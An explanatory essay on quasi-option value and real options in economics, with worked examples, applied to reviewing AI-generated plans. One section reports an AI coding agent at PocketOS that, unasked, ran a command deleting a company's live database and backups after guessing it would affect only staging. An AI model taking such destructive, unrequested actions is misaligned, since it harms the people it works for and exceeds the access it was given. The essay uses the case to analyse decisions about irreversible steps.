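# Quasi-option value and real options: how much an irreversible choice should have to clear, and what this means for approving AI-generated plans

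## What makes a choice irreversible, and why can expected value mislead about it?

Quasi-option value, from environmental economics, and real options, from the study of business investment, are related ideas about irreversible choices. In both, a person or firm must decide whether to take an irreversible step without knowing how it will turn out, but will know more later. Waiting can then be worth more than acting, even when acting has a positive expected value. Economists developed the argument mostly between the 1960s and the 1990s, for decisions about wilderness, roads and factories. It is also relevant to AI systems, which now propose and carry out plans on people's behalf, because some steps in those plans, such as erasing a company's records, are hard or impossible to reverse.

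### The net present value rule

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a firm can spend 100 today on a machine that can make only one product. A year from now the machine will bring in 200 if buyers want the product and 30 if they don't, and the firm thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that they will want it. The expected payoff is 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 30 = 132.

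That money arrives in a year, so it is worth less than the same sum today, which the firm could invest in the meantime. Discounting corrects for this. If the firm can earn 10 per cent elsewhere, it divides next year's payoff by 1.1, which gives 120. Subtracting the price of the machine leaves 20. This is the net present value (NPV), which is the expected value of acting now minus that of never acting, with later payoffs discounted to today. The usual rule is to act if the NPV is positive, so the firm buys.

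Now suppose that a similar product goes on sale abroad this month, and that within a year its sales will show whether buyers want it. The firm can wait, buy the machine next year if the news is good, and otherwise keep its money. On the same figures, waiting is worth about 45 today, more than twice the value of buying now. (The firm has a 60 per cent chance of making a purchase worth 81.8 next year, and 0.6 × 81.8 / 1.1 = 44.6.) The earlier calculation of 20 was correct, but it compared buying now only with never buying and left out the option to wait.

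The gap exists because the firm cannot get its 100 back. If the seller refunded the full price after a failure, buying now would be worth 45.5, slightly more than waiting. If the seller refunded only 60, buying now would be worth 30.9, less than waiting.

### Degrees of irreversibility

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its manual on cost-benefit analysis and the environment, defines a decision as irreversible when it commits resources or generates costs that nobody can later recover. The firm's machine fits this definition, as does a fishing fleet, the standard example in the literature on natural resources. A decision can also cause an irreversible loss of benefits, as when a farmer clears a forest whose species no one has studied.

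A more general definition depends on what a decision-maker can still do afterwards. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) uses a version from earlier theorists, in which one action preserves options better than another if, however events turn out, it leaves open every later action that the other does, and perhaps more. A related definition accounts for cost by calling one position more flexible than another if the decision-maker can reach more new positions from it for any given outlay. A position is perfectly irreversible if nothing the decision-maker does can alter what comes next. The world may still change by itself, as when a cleared hillside grows over regardless of what its owner does.

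Most choices can be undone to some degree, which depends on what undoing them costs, how long it takes, and how likely it is to work. Burned oil is gone for good. A depleted fish stock may recover, but no faster than the fish breed. The forest that regrows on an abandoned field may look like the original but differ in its ecology, so the recovery is only partial. Graham-Tomasi noted that most of the literature deals with perfectly irreversible choices. Results for that case do not carry over unchanged to a step that can be reversed nine times in ten for a modest fee.

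Inaction can also be irreversible. In the OECD chapter's discussion of climate policy, governments cannot recover what they spend on cutting emissions, but if they delay, they cannot reverse the warming that builds up in the meantime.

### When waiting is worth something

Waiting beat buying in the machine example because four conditions held together. The payoff was uncertain, the firm could not recover its money, information was on its way, and the firm was free to delay. (The OECD chapter lists three, since it treats the last two as one, "waiting and learning".)

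If any one of them is missing, the advantage of waiting disappears. If the firm knew for certain that the machine would bring in 132, waiting would give it the same gain of 20 a year late, worth 18.2 today. The same holds if the payoff stays uncertain but the firm learns nothing new during the year. A full buy-back price, as above, makes buying now the better choice. And if the seller's offer ends tonight, the firm cannot wait, so the NPV rule is the right one to use.

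The conditions do not include risk aversion, the preference for a sure sum over a gamble with the same average. The firm in the example cares only about average payoffs and still does better to wait. This distinguishes quasi-option value from the older concept of option value.

### How the names arose

The older idea comes from *Collective-consumption services of individual-consumption goods* (Weisbrod, 1964), which considered a privately owned park with a unique attraction, such as the giant trees of Sequoia. Even if the owner charged each visitor the most they would pay, the park might not cover its costs and would then close. Yet many people who are not visiting now would pay something to keep the possibility of a visit, and the owner has no way to charge them. Weisbrod called this willingness to pay "option demand". He thought it significant for goods that people buy rarely and unpredictably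 and that are very expensive to bring back once production stops, which is already a form of irreversibility.

*The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Reiling and Anderson, 1980) traces the long dispute that followed. Long argued in 1967 that option value was only another name for consumer's surplus, the difference between what people would pay for a good and what they do pay. He also dismissed Weisbrod's condition about restarting costs, which he thought meant only that correct decisions matter more when wrong ones are expensive to reverse. Cicchetti and Freeman then rebuilt the concept on risk aversion in 1971. In this line of work, option value is the most a person would pay today to secure future access, minus the surplus that person can expect from it. Economists eventually agreed that this difference can be positive or negative, which made it a poor basis for a general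 argument for preservation.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wild area that a developer could build on now or later, but that no one could restore afterwards. They found that leaving it alone had an extra value, even for a decision-maker indifferent to risk, because people might learn in the meantime what the area was worth. They called this quasi-option value (QOV). Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later explained that "quasi" distinguished it from Cicchetti and Freeman's concept. QOV is the gain from being able to use later information, given that one has not yet committed.

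Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result in the same year, starting from a plan for a ring road around Paris that would have run through public forest. He showed, again without assuming risk aversion, that a planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often. He called this the irreversibility effect, a name that now covers the broader claim that the prospect of better information should make today's choice less irreversible. Fisher wrote in 1997 that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had replaced uncertain quantities with averages in this way.

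The work on business investment developed separately. In 1986 McDonald and Siegel calculated when a firm should pay a fixed cost for a project whose value changes randomly. Their results and others from those years implied that a firm should often wait until the project is worth at least twice its cost. Dixit and Pindyck turned this work into a general theory in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, which compared investment opportunities to financial call options. A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. A firm that could build a factory holds a similar right and uses it up by building, so the value of that right belongs among the costs of building. "Real" options are such options on physical projects. Economists still disagree about how close the two traditions are. Fisher argued that the two option values are formally equivalent,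 while Traeger showed in 2014 that they are distinct, though related.

### A deletion at PocketOS

The same reasoning applies when an AI system proposes plans and a reviewer, either a person or another program, approves, postpones or rejects each one before anyone carries it out. Suppose the reviewer ranks the plans by estimated value and approves the highest, and some of the plans contain an irreversible step.

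An AI agent took such a step on 24 April 2026, the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry. PocketOS, which sells software to car rental businesses, was using the programming tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for tests, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It then sent a single command to Railway, the company's cloud provider, that erased the live database. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quoted a post by the founder, Jer Crane, saying that the deletion took nine seconds and needed no confirmation. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reported that the recent backups were also erased because they were on the same storage volume.

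Accounts of the agent's instructions differ. Business Today reports that the agent misread an order to "clean up unused resources". But in the explanation that Crane later obtained from the agent and published, the agent wrote that nobody had asked for any deletion and that it had guessed the command would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own conduct, given on request afterwards, is weak evidence of why it acted, though this one fits what the command did.

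It is harder to say how irreversible the deletion was than the headlines suggested. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to restore it, but a program that deleted one through the API, which lets software send Railway commands, had no such window. A Railway employee explained the difference to another customer in *Postgres volume lost*, a thread on the company's help forum. PocketOS's only usable backup was three months old, and Jacobs described Crane spending hours with clients rebuilding their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

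Railway then recovered the data. In a blog post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, Railway described the old API deletion as having "no way to undo it" and announced the same 48-hour window for API deletions as for the dashboard. The deletion turned out to be reversible, but the disruption to PocketOS and its clients lasted more than 30 hours, according to MITSMR Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. PocketOS had no assurance of recovery on 24 April, and a reviewer judging the command beforehand would have had Railway's documentation to go by, which described the deletion as permanent.

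All four conditions for waiting were present. It was uncertain which environment the volume served, and no one could count on getting the data back. Checking the volume's identifier or Railway's documentation would probably have settled the matter, and nothing in the reports suggests that the task could not wait a few minutes. The reports do not describe any weighing of payoffs, so the case is poor evidence against expected value as a method, but it does show how a comparison of expected values could go wrong. A reviewer choosing only between deleting the volume and leaving the mismatch alone might have approved the deletion on a favourable estimate. Checking the volume first and then deciding would very likely have been better than either, but the comparison could have shown this only if someone had included that option.

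Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, argues from Arrow and Fisher and from Dixit and Pindyck that optimising expected value, the approach behind most AI design, treats each decision as a one-off calculation and therefore commits too early to irreversible acts. This claim is stronger than the theory supports. In the OECD chapter's model, as in the machine example, the decision rule is expected value throughout, and the only change is that waiting becomes one of the options compared. A system that scores each plan as a one-off is biased towards committing too early wherever waiting would bring useful information, but a system that plans several steps ahead and allows for what it will learn does not have this bias. How many AI systems score plans as one-offs is an empirical question.

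A reviewer will often not know which kind of system produced the estimates. Suppose one plan scores 10 but includes an irreversible step, while another scores 8 and leaves every later choice open. Should the first plan have to clear an extra margin because of that step? If so, how large should the margin be, and what happens when the estimate of 10 already allows for the chance to wait?

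## Why does the chance to learn add value to waiting?

The margin an irreversible step should have to clear depends on what the decision-maker could learn by waiting and what they could then do with that knowledge. Arrow and Fisher worked this out for wild land, and Henry for public forest, using only two periods, today and later. Their model can be solved by hand and gives the margin as a number.

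### A valley with two choices

A planner must decide today whether to develop a valley or preserve it. If the planner preserves it, they can make the same choice again in the second period, but development is permanent because nobody can restore the valley. The planner knows what development would pay in each period, but not what the intact valley will be worth later. *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) gives a reason to expect this ignorance. Most endangered species live undiscovered in tropical forests, so nobody can say whether a particular tract holds a cancer treatment, a better crop or nothing of use.

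In the basic model, the planner learns what the valley is worth before making the second choice. This information is perfectly accurate, costs nothing and arrives whether or not anyone builds. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, stressed the importance of the assumption that learning doesn't depend on development. They defended it for natural areas by arguing that research reveals what a species is good for, while building on its habitat does not.

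Suppose that developing the valley pays 15 now and 45 later. Preserving it pays nothing now, and later pays either 100 or 0 with equal chance. All these figures are present values. The planner then has three sums to do:

- Developing now is worth 15 + 45 = 60.
- Preserving without any signal is worth 50. In the second period the planner knows no more than today, so keeping the valley still pays 50 on average. Developing it then would pay 45, so the planner keeps it.
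- Preserving with the signal is worth 72.5. If the news is good the planner keeps the valley and gets 100. If it is bad the planner develops and gets 45. The average is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 45 = 72.5.

Developing is worth 60, while preserving is worth 50 without the signal and 72.5 with it. The planner should therefore develop if there is no signal and wait if there is one. The QOV is the amount the signal adds to the value of preserving, 72.5 − 50 = 22.5.

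The signal adds nothing to the value of developing now, because a planner who has built gets 45 later whatever the signal shows. Irreversibility has no other effect in the model. If the planner could restore the valley for free, developing now would leave the second choice open, and would be worth 15 + 50 = 65 without the signal and 15 + 72.5 = 87.5 with it. Learning would add 22.5 to the value of both developing now and waiting, so developing now would be better by 15 with or without the signal. If restoring the valley cost something, the advantage of developing now with the signal would shrink, and waiting would be better at any cost above 30.

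### Why the value is never negative

The result does not depend on the numbers. Write P for what the preserved valley pays later and D for what the developed valley pays later, either of which may be uncertain. Write E[ ] for the average over all possible outcomes, and let a be what preserving pays today. Then:

Preserving without learning = a + max(E[P], E[D])

Preserving with learning = a + E[max(P, D)]

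QOV = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

The two values differ only in the order of two operations. Without learning, the planner has to average first and then take the larger figure. With learning, the planner sees the outcome, takes the larger figure in each case, and the averaging comes last. The proof that the second order is at least as good takes three steps:

1. In every outcome, the larger of P and D is at least as big as P. So its average is at least as big as the average of P, which means E[max(P, D)] ≥ E[P].
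2. By the same reasoning, E[max(P, D)] ≥ E[D].
3. A number that is at least E[P] and at least E[D] is at least whichever of them is larger. So the QOV is zero or positive.

Fisher reached the same conclusion in one line from Jensen's inequality, the theorem that the average value of a convex function is at least as large as the function's value at the average input. A convex function is one whose graph never bends downwards, and taking a maximum is convex. With D fixed at 45, the graph of max(P, 45) is flat until P reaches 45 and then climbs. Its height is 45 at P = 0 and 100 at P = 100, so the average height is 72.5. At the average value of P, which is 50, the height is only 50. The difference of 22.5 is the QOV.

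The proof also gives the size of the QOV. The larger of P and D equals P plus any amount by which D exceeds it. In the valley, D exceeds P only if the news is bad, and then by 45, so the average excess is 22.5. P exceeds D only if the news is good, and then by 55, so the average excess is 27.5. The QOV is always the smaller of these two averages, here 22.5. It is the average loss from the mistakes the planner would make by having to choose later without the news.

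Fisher and Hanemann applied the formula to a partly hypothetical case. A wild perennial relative of corn grows in the Sierra de Manantlán in Jalisco, Mexico. Crossing it with farmed corn, which is annual, could produce a hybrid that spares farmers the cost of replanting each year. Clearing the mountainside would have destroyed that possibility. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25 per cent chance that preserving the land would bring any benefit, up to $6.82 billion, and a 90 per cent chance that developing it would, up to $7 billion. The average future benefit was $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development.

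Development looks about four times as good as preservation. The QOV was still $0.328 billion, because in some outcomes the hybrid turns out to be worth more than the cleared land. On these figures, development is justified only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. A planner who ignored the signal would develop for any positive excess. Fisher and Hanemann chose the probabilities themselves, and they admitted to a kind of cheating, since botanists had already found the grass. The calculation makes most sense if set in 1976, the year before the discovery. It illustrates the method but is weak evidence of how large such values usually are.

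Like the machine example, the proof does not assume risk aversion. Fisher and Hanemann pointed out that the payoffs could be measured in units of utility, which already account for a person's attitude to risk, rather than in money, and the three steps would still hold. In the valley, waiting is the riskier choice. It yields 100 or 45, while developing now yields a certain 60, so a planner who disliked risk strongly enough would develop now. The argument for waiting is therefore different from an argument for avoiding risk, although people often confuse the two.

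### What the 1974 papers claimed

Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, quotes Arrow and Fisher as identifying QOV with "a reduction in net benefits from development". A planner who has ignored the signal can therefore correct the calculation by subtracting a charge of 22.5 from the value of development. That leaves 60 − 22.5 = 37.5, which is less than the 50 from preserving, so the planner correctly chooses to preserve. Krutilla and Fisher later described QOV as this charge, and other economists have called it a "shadow tax" on development. Graham-Tomasi proposed the separate name "quasi-option tax" because the right charge can differ from the gain from learning when a planner can choose to develop only part of the land.

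As Fisher and Hanemann (1985) reminded a critic in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, Arrow and Fisher's original paper treated irreversibility as something that lowers the benefits of an action, which the decision-maker then weighs against the costs in the usual way. Arrow and Fisher never claimed that people should avoid irreversible acts. If developing the valley paid 30 today instead of 15, developing now would be worth 75 and waiting would be worth 72.5. The planner should then build at once, even though the valley would be lost for good and the uncertainty would later be resolved.

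The model also shows why a planner who treats averages as if they were certain, a habit Henry criticised, may wrongly choose irreversible development but never wrongly choose to preserve. Replacing P by its average can only lower the value of preserving, and it leaves the value of developing now unchanged, because developing now leaves no later choice for the news to inform.

In the valley example, a planner who expects no signal should develop if doing so yields more than 5 today, because preserving is better by 5 on average later. With the signal, developing has to yield more than 27.5 today. The difference between these hurdles, 22.5, is the QOV. If developing yields between 5 and 27.5, a planner who expects the signal but decides by averaging will destroy a valley that should have been kept for the time being. Averaging does no harm outside that range, so a planner who has used it needs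 to redo only the old decisions where development came out ahead by less than the QOV.

Both hurdles assume that the planner develops the whole valley or none of it. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the conclusions change when the planner can choose how much to develop.

### What the signal is worth

The planner should be willing to pay at most 12.5 for the signal, which is less than the QOV of 22.5. The QOV measures the gain over preserving the valley without the signal, which yields 50. But without the signal, the planner would develop the valley and collect 60. With the signal, the planner waits and gets 72.5, a gain of 12.5.

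Hanemann explains the difference by reading QOV as a conditional value of information, which is what the signal is worth to someone who will preserve the valley today in any case. The ordinary value of information in decision theory textbooks leaves today's choice open, so it compares the best plan with the signal to the best plan without it. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) uses the same conditional reading to distinguish QOV from the Dixit–Pindyck option value.

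Hanemann described option value as "distinct from but bounded by" the value of information in the overall decision. That phrase is easy to read as a ceiling, which would make QOV the smaller of the two. The cases that Fisher and Hanemann worked through show the opposite. QOV is equal to or greater than the ordinary value of information, so the bound is a floor. Fisher and Krutilla had already given the same direction in 1983. The valley shows how the gap opens as the immediate payoff from developing rises:

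| Developing pays today | Developing now is worth | Best choice without the signal | Best choice with the signal | Gain to the whole decision | QOV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47 | Preserve (50) | Preserve (72.5) | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 15 | 60 | Develop (60) | Preserve (72.5) | 12.5 | 22.5 |
| 30 | 75 | Develop (75) | Develop (75) | 0 | 22.5 |

As immediate development becomes more profitable, the QOV stays at 22.5, because it depends only on what can happen to an intact valley. The value of the signal to the whole decision falls, and reaches zero once the planner would develop immediately regardless.

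Economists have mixed these quantities up more than once. Conrad argued in 1980, using a numerical example, that QOV and the value of information were the same. Graham-Tomasi traced the match in that example to an unstated assumption that preserving was the best choice both with and without learning, as in the first row of the table. Freeman argued in 1984 that QOV could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preserving, which is the value of preserving with learning minus the value of developing now. That net benefit can be negative, as in the last row, where it is 72.5 − 75 = −2.5 while the QOV is 22.5.

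The definition of QOV is still unsettled. The OECD chapter defines it as the expected value of waiting minus the better of the two immediate commitments, developing now or preserving for ever. In the valley that comes to 12.5, the gain to the whole decision. Anyone using a published figure for QOV as a charge against development should first check which of the two definitions it follows. Subtracting 12.5 from the 60 that developing now is worth leaves 47.5, which is below the 50 from preserving, so the planner would not develop. But if developing paid 20 today, it would be worth 65, and subtracting 12.5 would leave 52.5. The planner would then develop, which would be a mistake because waiting is worth 72.5.

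The distinction also determines how much to spend on information. Fisher and Hanemann noted in their 1985 reply that information is not worth buying if it costs more than it adds to the value of the whole decision. Suppose that a biological survey of the valley costs 15. A planner who commissions it and waits ends up with 72.5 − 15 = 57.5, which is less than the 60 from developing immediately. The planner should pay at most 72.5 − 60 = 12.5 for the survey. A planner who used the QOV as the budget would overspend by up to 10.

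Fisher and Hanemann (1989) suggested measuring QOV by asking planners what they would pay for information about future benefits, on the assumption that they do not develop today. A consistent planner would answer 22.5 for the valley under that assumption, but 12.5 if the interviewer left it out.

Even a free signal is worth more if it comes sooner. If the planner learned the truth before today's choice, they would preserve in the good case for 100 and develop at once in the bad case for 60, an average of 80. Waiting for the signal gives an average of 72.5. The difference is 7.5 because there is a one-half chance of the bad case, where waiting loses the 15 that immediate development would have added.

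### When the quasi-option value is zero

The proof allows the QOV to be zero, and there are three ways for this to happen.

In the simplest case, as with the machine, no signal arrives before the second choice. If the survey of the valley's species will not finish by then, preserving is worth 50, even if the planner describes it as waiting for more information. Developing now is worth 60, so delay would lose 10.

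Uncertainty adds value to waiting only if the news could change the later choice. Suppose the preserved valley will be worth either 100 or 1,000. The uncertainty is far greater than before, but the planner will keep the valley in either case because both figures are above 45. Choosing after the news therefore gives the same expected value as choosing on the averages, and the QOV is zero. Graham-Tomasi put the general condition in terms of regret. If there is no outcome in which the planner would want to reverse the first decision, the prospect of learning has no effect on it.

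Weak evidence can fail this condition too. In his 1993 chapter, Graham-Tomasi represents a signal as a message that leads the planner to revise the probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. The proof above still holds if P stands for the revised average after each message. Suppose a survey reports that the valley is either valuable or worthless, and is right 80 per cent of the time whichever is true. A favourable report raises the average value of preserving to 80, and the planner preserves. An unfavourable one lowers it to 20, and the planner develops for 45. Each report is equally likely, so preserving today is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 45 = 62.5, and the QOV is 12.5.

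With a less accurate survey the figure drops quickly:

| Survey is right | Preserving today is worth | QOV | Choice today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent of the time | 72.5 | 22.5 | Preserve |
| 80 per cent | 62.5 | 12.5 | Preserve |
| 75 per cent | 60 | 10 | Either |
| 60 per cent | 52.5 | 2.5 | Develop |
| 55 per cent or less | 50 | 0 | Develop |

A survey that is between 55 and 75 per cent accurate still has some value to a planner who is preserving the valley anyway, but not enough to justify the delay. At 55 per cent, an unfavourable report lowers the average value of preserving only to 45, the same as the value of developing, so the planner has no reason to change course. A survey that is right 54 per cent of the time therefore has a QOV of zero, even though it is more informative than a coin toss.

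The remaining possibility is that the planner gets the news but can no longer act on it. Suppose that preserving the valley today means signing a treaty that forbids development forever. The planner will find out next period whether the valley is worth 100 or 0, but can't change the decision if it is worth 0. Preserving is worth 50 again. Fisher connected this case with the absence of a signal. The freedom to postpone has value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and is still free to choose. Delaying every irreversible step without using the delay to learn anything gives up the 15 that the valley would have yielded today and gains nothing in return.

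## How much better than its cost must an irreversible project be?

Arrow and Fisher's planner allows for irreversibility by subtracting a charge from the value of development. Economists who study business investment usually calculate an investment threshold instead, which is the value a project must reach before the firm should stop waiting and commit. They often state it as a multiple of the project's cost. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) explains the idea with a hypothetical widget factory, then works out the threshold for projects whose value never stops changing.

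### The widget factory

The factory costs 800, takes no time to build and makes one widget a year for ever at no further cost. The firm cannot get its 800 back once it has built the factory. A widget sells for 100 today. Next year the price will move to 150 or 50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 per cent.

If the firm builds today, it sells one widget now for 100 and one each year afterwards for an average of 100. The later sales are worth 1,000 in today's money, because 1,000 in the bank at 10 per cent pays 100 a year for ever. The factory is therefore worth 1,100 and its NPV is 300, so a firm that follows the NPV rule builds.

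If the firm waits a year, it can see whether the price has gone up and build only if it has. It then pays 800 for a factory worth 1,650. In today's money, the cost is 727 and the factory is worth 1,500, a gain of 773. The price has a one-half chance of going up, so waiting is worth 386.

Waiting is better by 86. This is the Dixit–Pindyck option value, the gain from choosing between now and next year instead of between now and never. It combines three effects of the delay, here in rounded figures:

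- The firm loses 100, because it has no widget to sell this year.
- It gains 73 in interest by keeping its 800 for another year.
- It gains 114 by not building in the bad case. At a price of 50 the factory would be worth 550 next year, which is 250 less than it cost. That loss comes to 227 in today's money, and there is a one-half chance of it.

If the factory were cheaper, the firm would save less interest by waiting and lose less in the bad case, but it would still miss a sale worth 100. At a cost of 642, building today and waiting are equally good, and below that the firm should build today. Under the NPV rule, the firm would build at any cost up to 1,100, the value of the factory. So in this example, a project should be worth about 1.7 times its cost before the firm commits to it.

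The firm also has to be much more confident of a price rise than the NPV rule requires. With the cost back at 800, the NPV is positive if the chance of a rise is above 20 per cent, but building at once is better than waiting only if the chance is above 88 per cent.

Pindyck pointed out that a futures market would not change the decision. If the firm could sell widgets in advance at the expected price of 100, it could build today and lock in a gain of 300, but that is still less than the 386 it can expect from waiting. Hedging narrows the range of outcomes but doesn't raise the average, as waiting does.

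### Why only the bad news counts

Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) had already stated this comparison as a general rule. A firm should make an irreversible investment only if delay would cost more than the expected loss from a mistake, which is the probability that later news will show the investment was a mistake, multiplied by the average size of the mistake. For the widget factory, delay costs the lost sale less the interest, which is 100 − 73 = 27. The chance of a mistake is one half and its size is 227, so the expected loss is 114. This is more than the cost of delay, so the firm should wait.

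The rule makes no reference to how good the good news might be. The table changes the two possible prices and keeps everything else the same:

| Price next year | NPV of building today | Value of waiting | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 or 50 | 300 | 386 | 86 |
| 250 or 50 | 800 | 886 | 86 |
| 1,000 or 50 | 4,550 | 4,636 | 86 |
| 150 or 30 | 200 | 386 | 186 |
| 85 or 75 | 100 | 73 | −27 |

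Raising the good price from 150 to 1,000 makes the project far more valuable but gives the firm no more reason to build today instead of waiting. If the price goes up, the firm will own the factory either way, and waiting will have cost it 27 however high the price is. Lowering the bad price from 50 to 30 adds 100 to the gain from waiting, because a firm that had already built would lose more if the price fell, while one that had waited would not build. Economists call this the bad news principle.

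So the size of a project's NPV is a poor guide to when to start it. The firm should postpone a project with an NPV of 4,550 but immediately start the factory in the last row, which has an NPV of 100, because that factory is worth more than its cost even at the lower price. Bernanke noted that such pairs are easy to construct, and that the NPV of the project to postpone can be arbitrarily large.

*More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* describes the trade-off differently, as a loss of earnings in exchange for a lower investment cost. Building the widget factory today brings in 1,100 and costs 800. Waiting brings in 750 on average and costs 364, because half the time the firm earns nothing and spends nothing. By waiting, the firm gives up 350 in earnings and saves 436 in cost, so waiting is again worth 86 more. The two descriptions group the same sums differently. Bernanke's is more convenient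 for judging a single plan, since it uses the probability that the plan will prove a mistake and how bad the mistake would be.

Bernanke wanted to explain why investment collapses in recessions. In one of his examples, energy exporters form a cartel and nobody knows how long it will last. Firms could invest in machines that use a lot of energy or in machines that save it. Either kind looks better than holding resources that earn nothing, but firms may still hold back because they could not convert the machine if they chose the wrong kind. Investment can then fall sharply even though every firm has a profitable project available.

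### Projects whose value never settles

The widget price changes once. Most firms face prices that keep moving, so there is no date after which they know everything. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, the working paper behind their 1986 article, solved the problem for a firm that can pay a fixed cost I at any time and receive a project worth V. The firm can see what V is today, but V moves as a random walk in percentage terms:

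dV = αV dt + σV dz

Here dV is the change in value over a short time dt, α is the average growth rate, and σ is the volatility, the typical size of the random changes over a year. dz is a random draw that averages zero and does not depend on earlier draws. With a volatility of 0.2, the value usually ends the year within about 20 per cent of where average growth alone would have put it.

The firm is in the same position as an investor who holds a call option with no expiry date. Unlike a shareholder, the holder of such an option receives no dividends. Pindyck compared this to an apartment building. The owner earns rent and also gains if the building rises in value, while someone with the right to build it later gains only from the rise. The rent, as a yearly fraction of the building's value, is the cost of waiting, δ. It equals the total return investors require on the project minus its growth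 rate, α.

Let F(V) be what the right to invest is worth when the project is worth V. While the firm waits, this right pays no income, so its value has to grow fast enough to give investors their required return. That requirement leads to an equation:

½σ²V²F″ + (r − δ)VF′ − rF = 0

Here r is the interest rate, F′ is the slope of F and F″ is its curvature. Uncertainty enters through the curvature. Because F bends upwards, random movements in V raise F on average, by Jensen's inequality, which also explains the valley's QOV.

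Many functions satisfy the equation, and three boundary conditions pick out the right one and the investment threshold V*:

- F(0) = 0. A project whose value has fallen to zero stays there, so the right to invest in it is worthless.
- F(V*) = V* − I. At the threshold, the right to invest is worth exactly what the firm gets by using it.
- F′(V*) = 1. At the threshold, the value of waiting rises with V at the same rate as the value of investing. If the two lines met at an angle, the firm could do better by investing at some other value. Economists call this "smooth pasting".

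The solution then takes three steps:

1. Try F = aV^β, where a and β are constants. Substituting this into the equation leaves ½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0. The condition F(0) = 0 rules out the negative solution, so β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}.
2. The smooth pasting condition says that βaV*^(β−1) = 1. Multiplying both sides by V*/β gives aV*^β = V*/β, so the right to invest is worth V*/β at the threshold.
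3. By the second boundary condition it is also worth V* − I. Setting the two equal gives V* = I·β/(β − 1).

When δ is positive, β is greater than 1, so the threshold is above the cost. The project has to be worth at least β/(β − 1) times its cost.

### How large the multiple is

With an interest rate of 4 per cent, a cost of waiting of 4 per cent and a volatility of 0.2, r − δ is zero and 2r/σ² is 2. Then β = ½ + √(¼ + 2) = 2, and the project should be worth at least twice its cost before it goes ahead. McDonald and Siegel gave this as a rule of thumb. The multiple is 2 whenever the project's value has no tendency to grow and its variance (σ²) equals the interest rate. A volatility of 0.2 is about that of the stock market, and Pindyck considered 0.2 and 0.3 conservative for many projects.

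The multiple changes a good deal with the inputs. All the rows below use an interest rate of 4 per cent:

| Volatility | Cost of waiting per year | β | Multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 per cent | 3.37 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 4 per cent | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 4 per cent | 1.57 | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 4 per cent | 1.37 | 3.7 |
| 0.2 | 2 per cent | 1.41 | 3.4 |
| 0.2 | 8 per cent | 3.56 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 16 per cent | 7.27 | 1.2 |
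| 0.2 | 100 per cent | 49.0 | 1.02 |

Higher volatility raises the value of the right to invest and makes the firm less willing to use it. Pindyck thought this might explain why, when the price of oil fell and became harder to predict in the mid-1980s, oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases while spending less on developing them.

A firm that waits until a project is worth twice its cost may never invest. If the project is worth exactly its cost today and its value has no tendency to grow, that value has only a one-half chance of ever doubling, and otherwise it eventually dwindles away. This policy is still worth 0.25 for every 1 of cost, while investing today has a net value of zero.

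A firm loses little by investing slightly below the threshold. With a multiple of 2 and a cost of 1, the right to invest in a project worth V is worth V²/4, and investing at once yields V − 1. A firm that invests when the project is worth 1.5 gets 0.5 and gives up a right worth 0.5625, a loss of about 0.06. At 1.8 the loss is 0.01. The loss is much larger, 0.25, if the firm invests as soon as the NPV reaches zero. Small errors in the threshold are hard to avoid because nobody knows a project's volatility precisely, and moving it from 0.2 to 0.3 moves the multiple from 2.0 to 2.8.

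### What a high cost of waiting does

The last rows of the table show the multiple falling towards 1 as the cost of waiting rises. If waiting a year would lose the firm income equal to the project's whole value, it has almost nothing to gain by waiting. It is then effectively choosing between investing now and never investing, so the NPV rule applies again. At the other extreme, if waiting cost nothing, the firm would never invest, however valuable the project became, because it could hold the right to invest and enjoy the same growth.

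Pindyck noted that the cost of waiting can include not only missed income but also the profits that competitors take while the firm holds back. McDonald and Siegel considered a project that might suddenly become worthless, for example because someone else invents a better product. They showed that the firm should add the yearly probability of this to its discount rate. With an interest rate of 4 per cent, a volatility of 0.2 and no growth, a 10 per cent chance of collapse each year lowers the multiple from 2.0 to about 1.5.

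Expected growth can raise the multiple even without uncertainty. In the row with a 2 per cent cost of waiting, the project's value grows by 2 per cent a year on average. Even if that growth were certain, the firm should wait until the project was worth twice its cost, because until then postponing the payment would save more than the delay lost. This part of the multiple is simple option value, and volatility raises the multiple from 2.0 to 3.4. In the rows with a 4 per cent cost of waiting, the value doesn't grow on average, so the whole margin comes from uncertainty.

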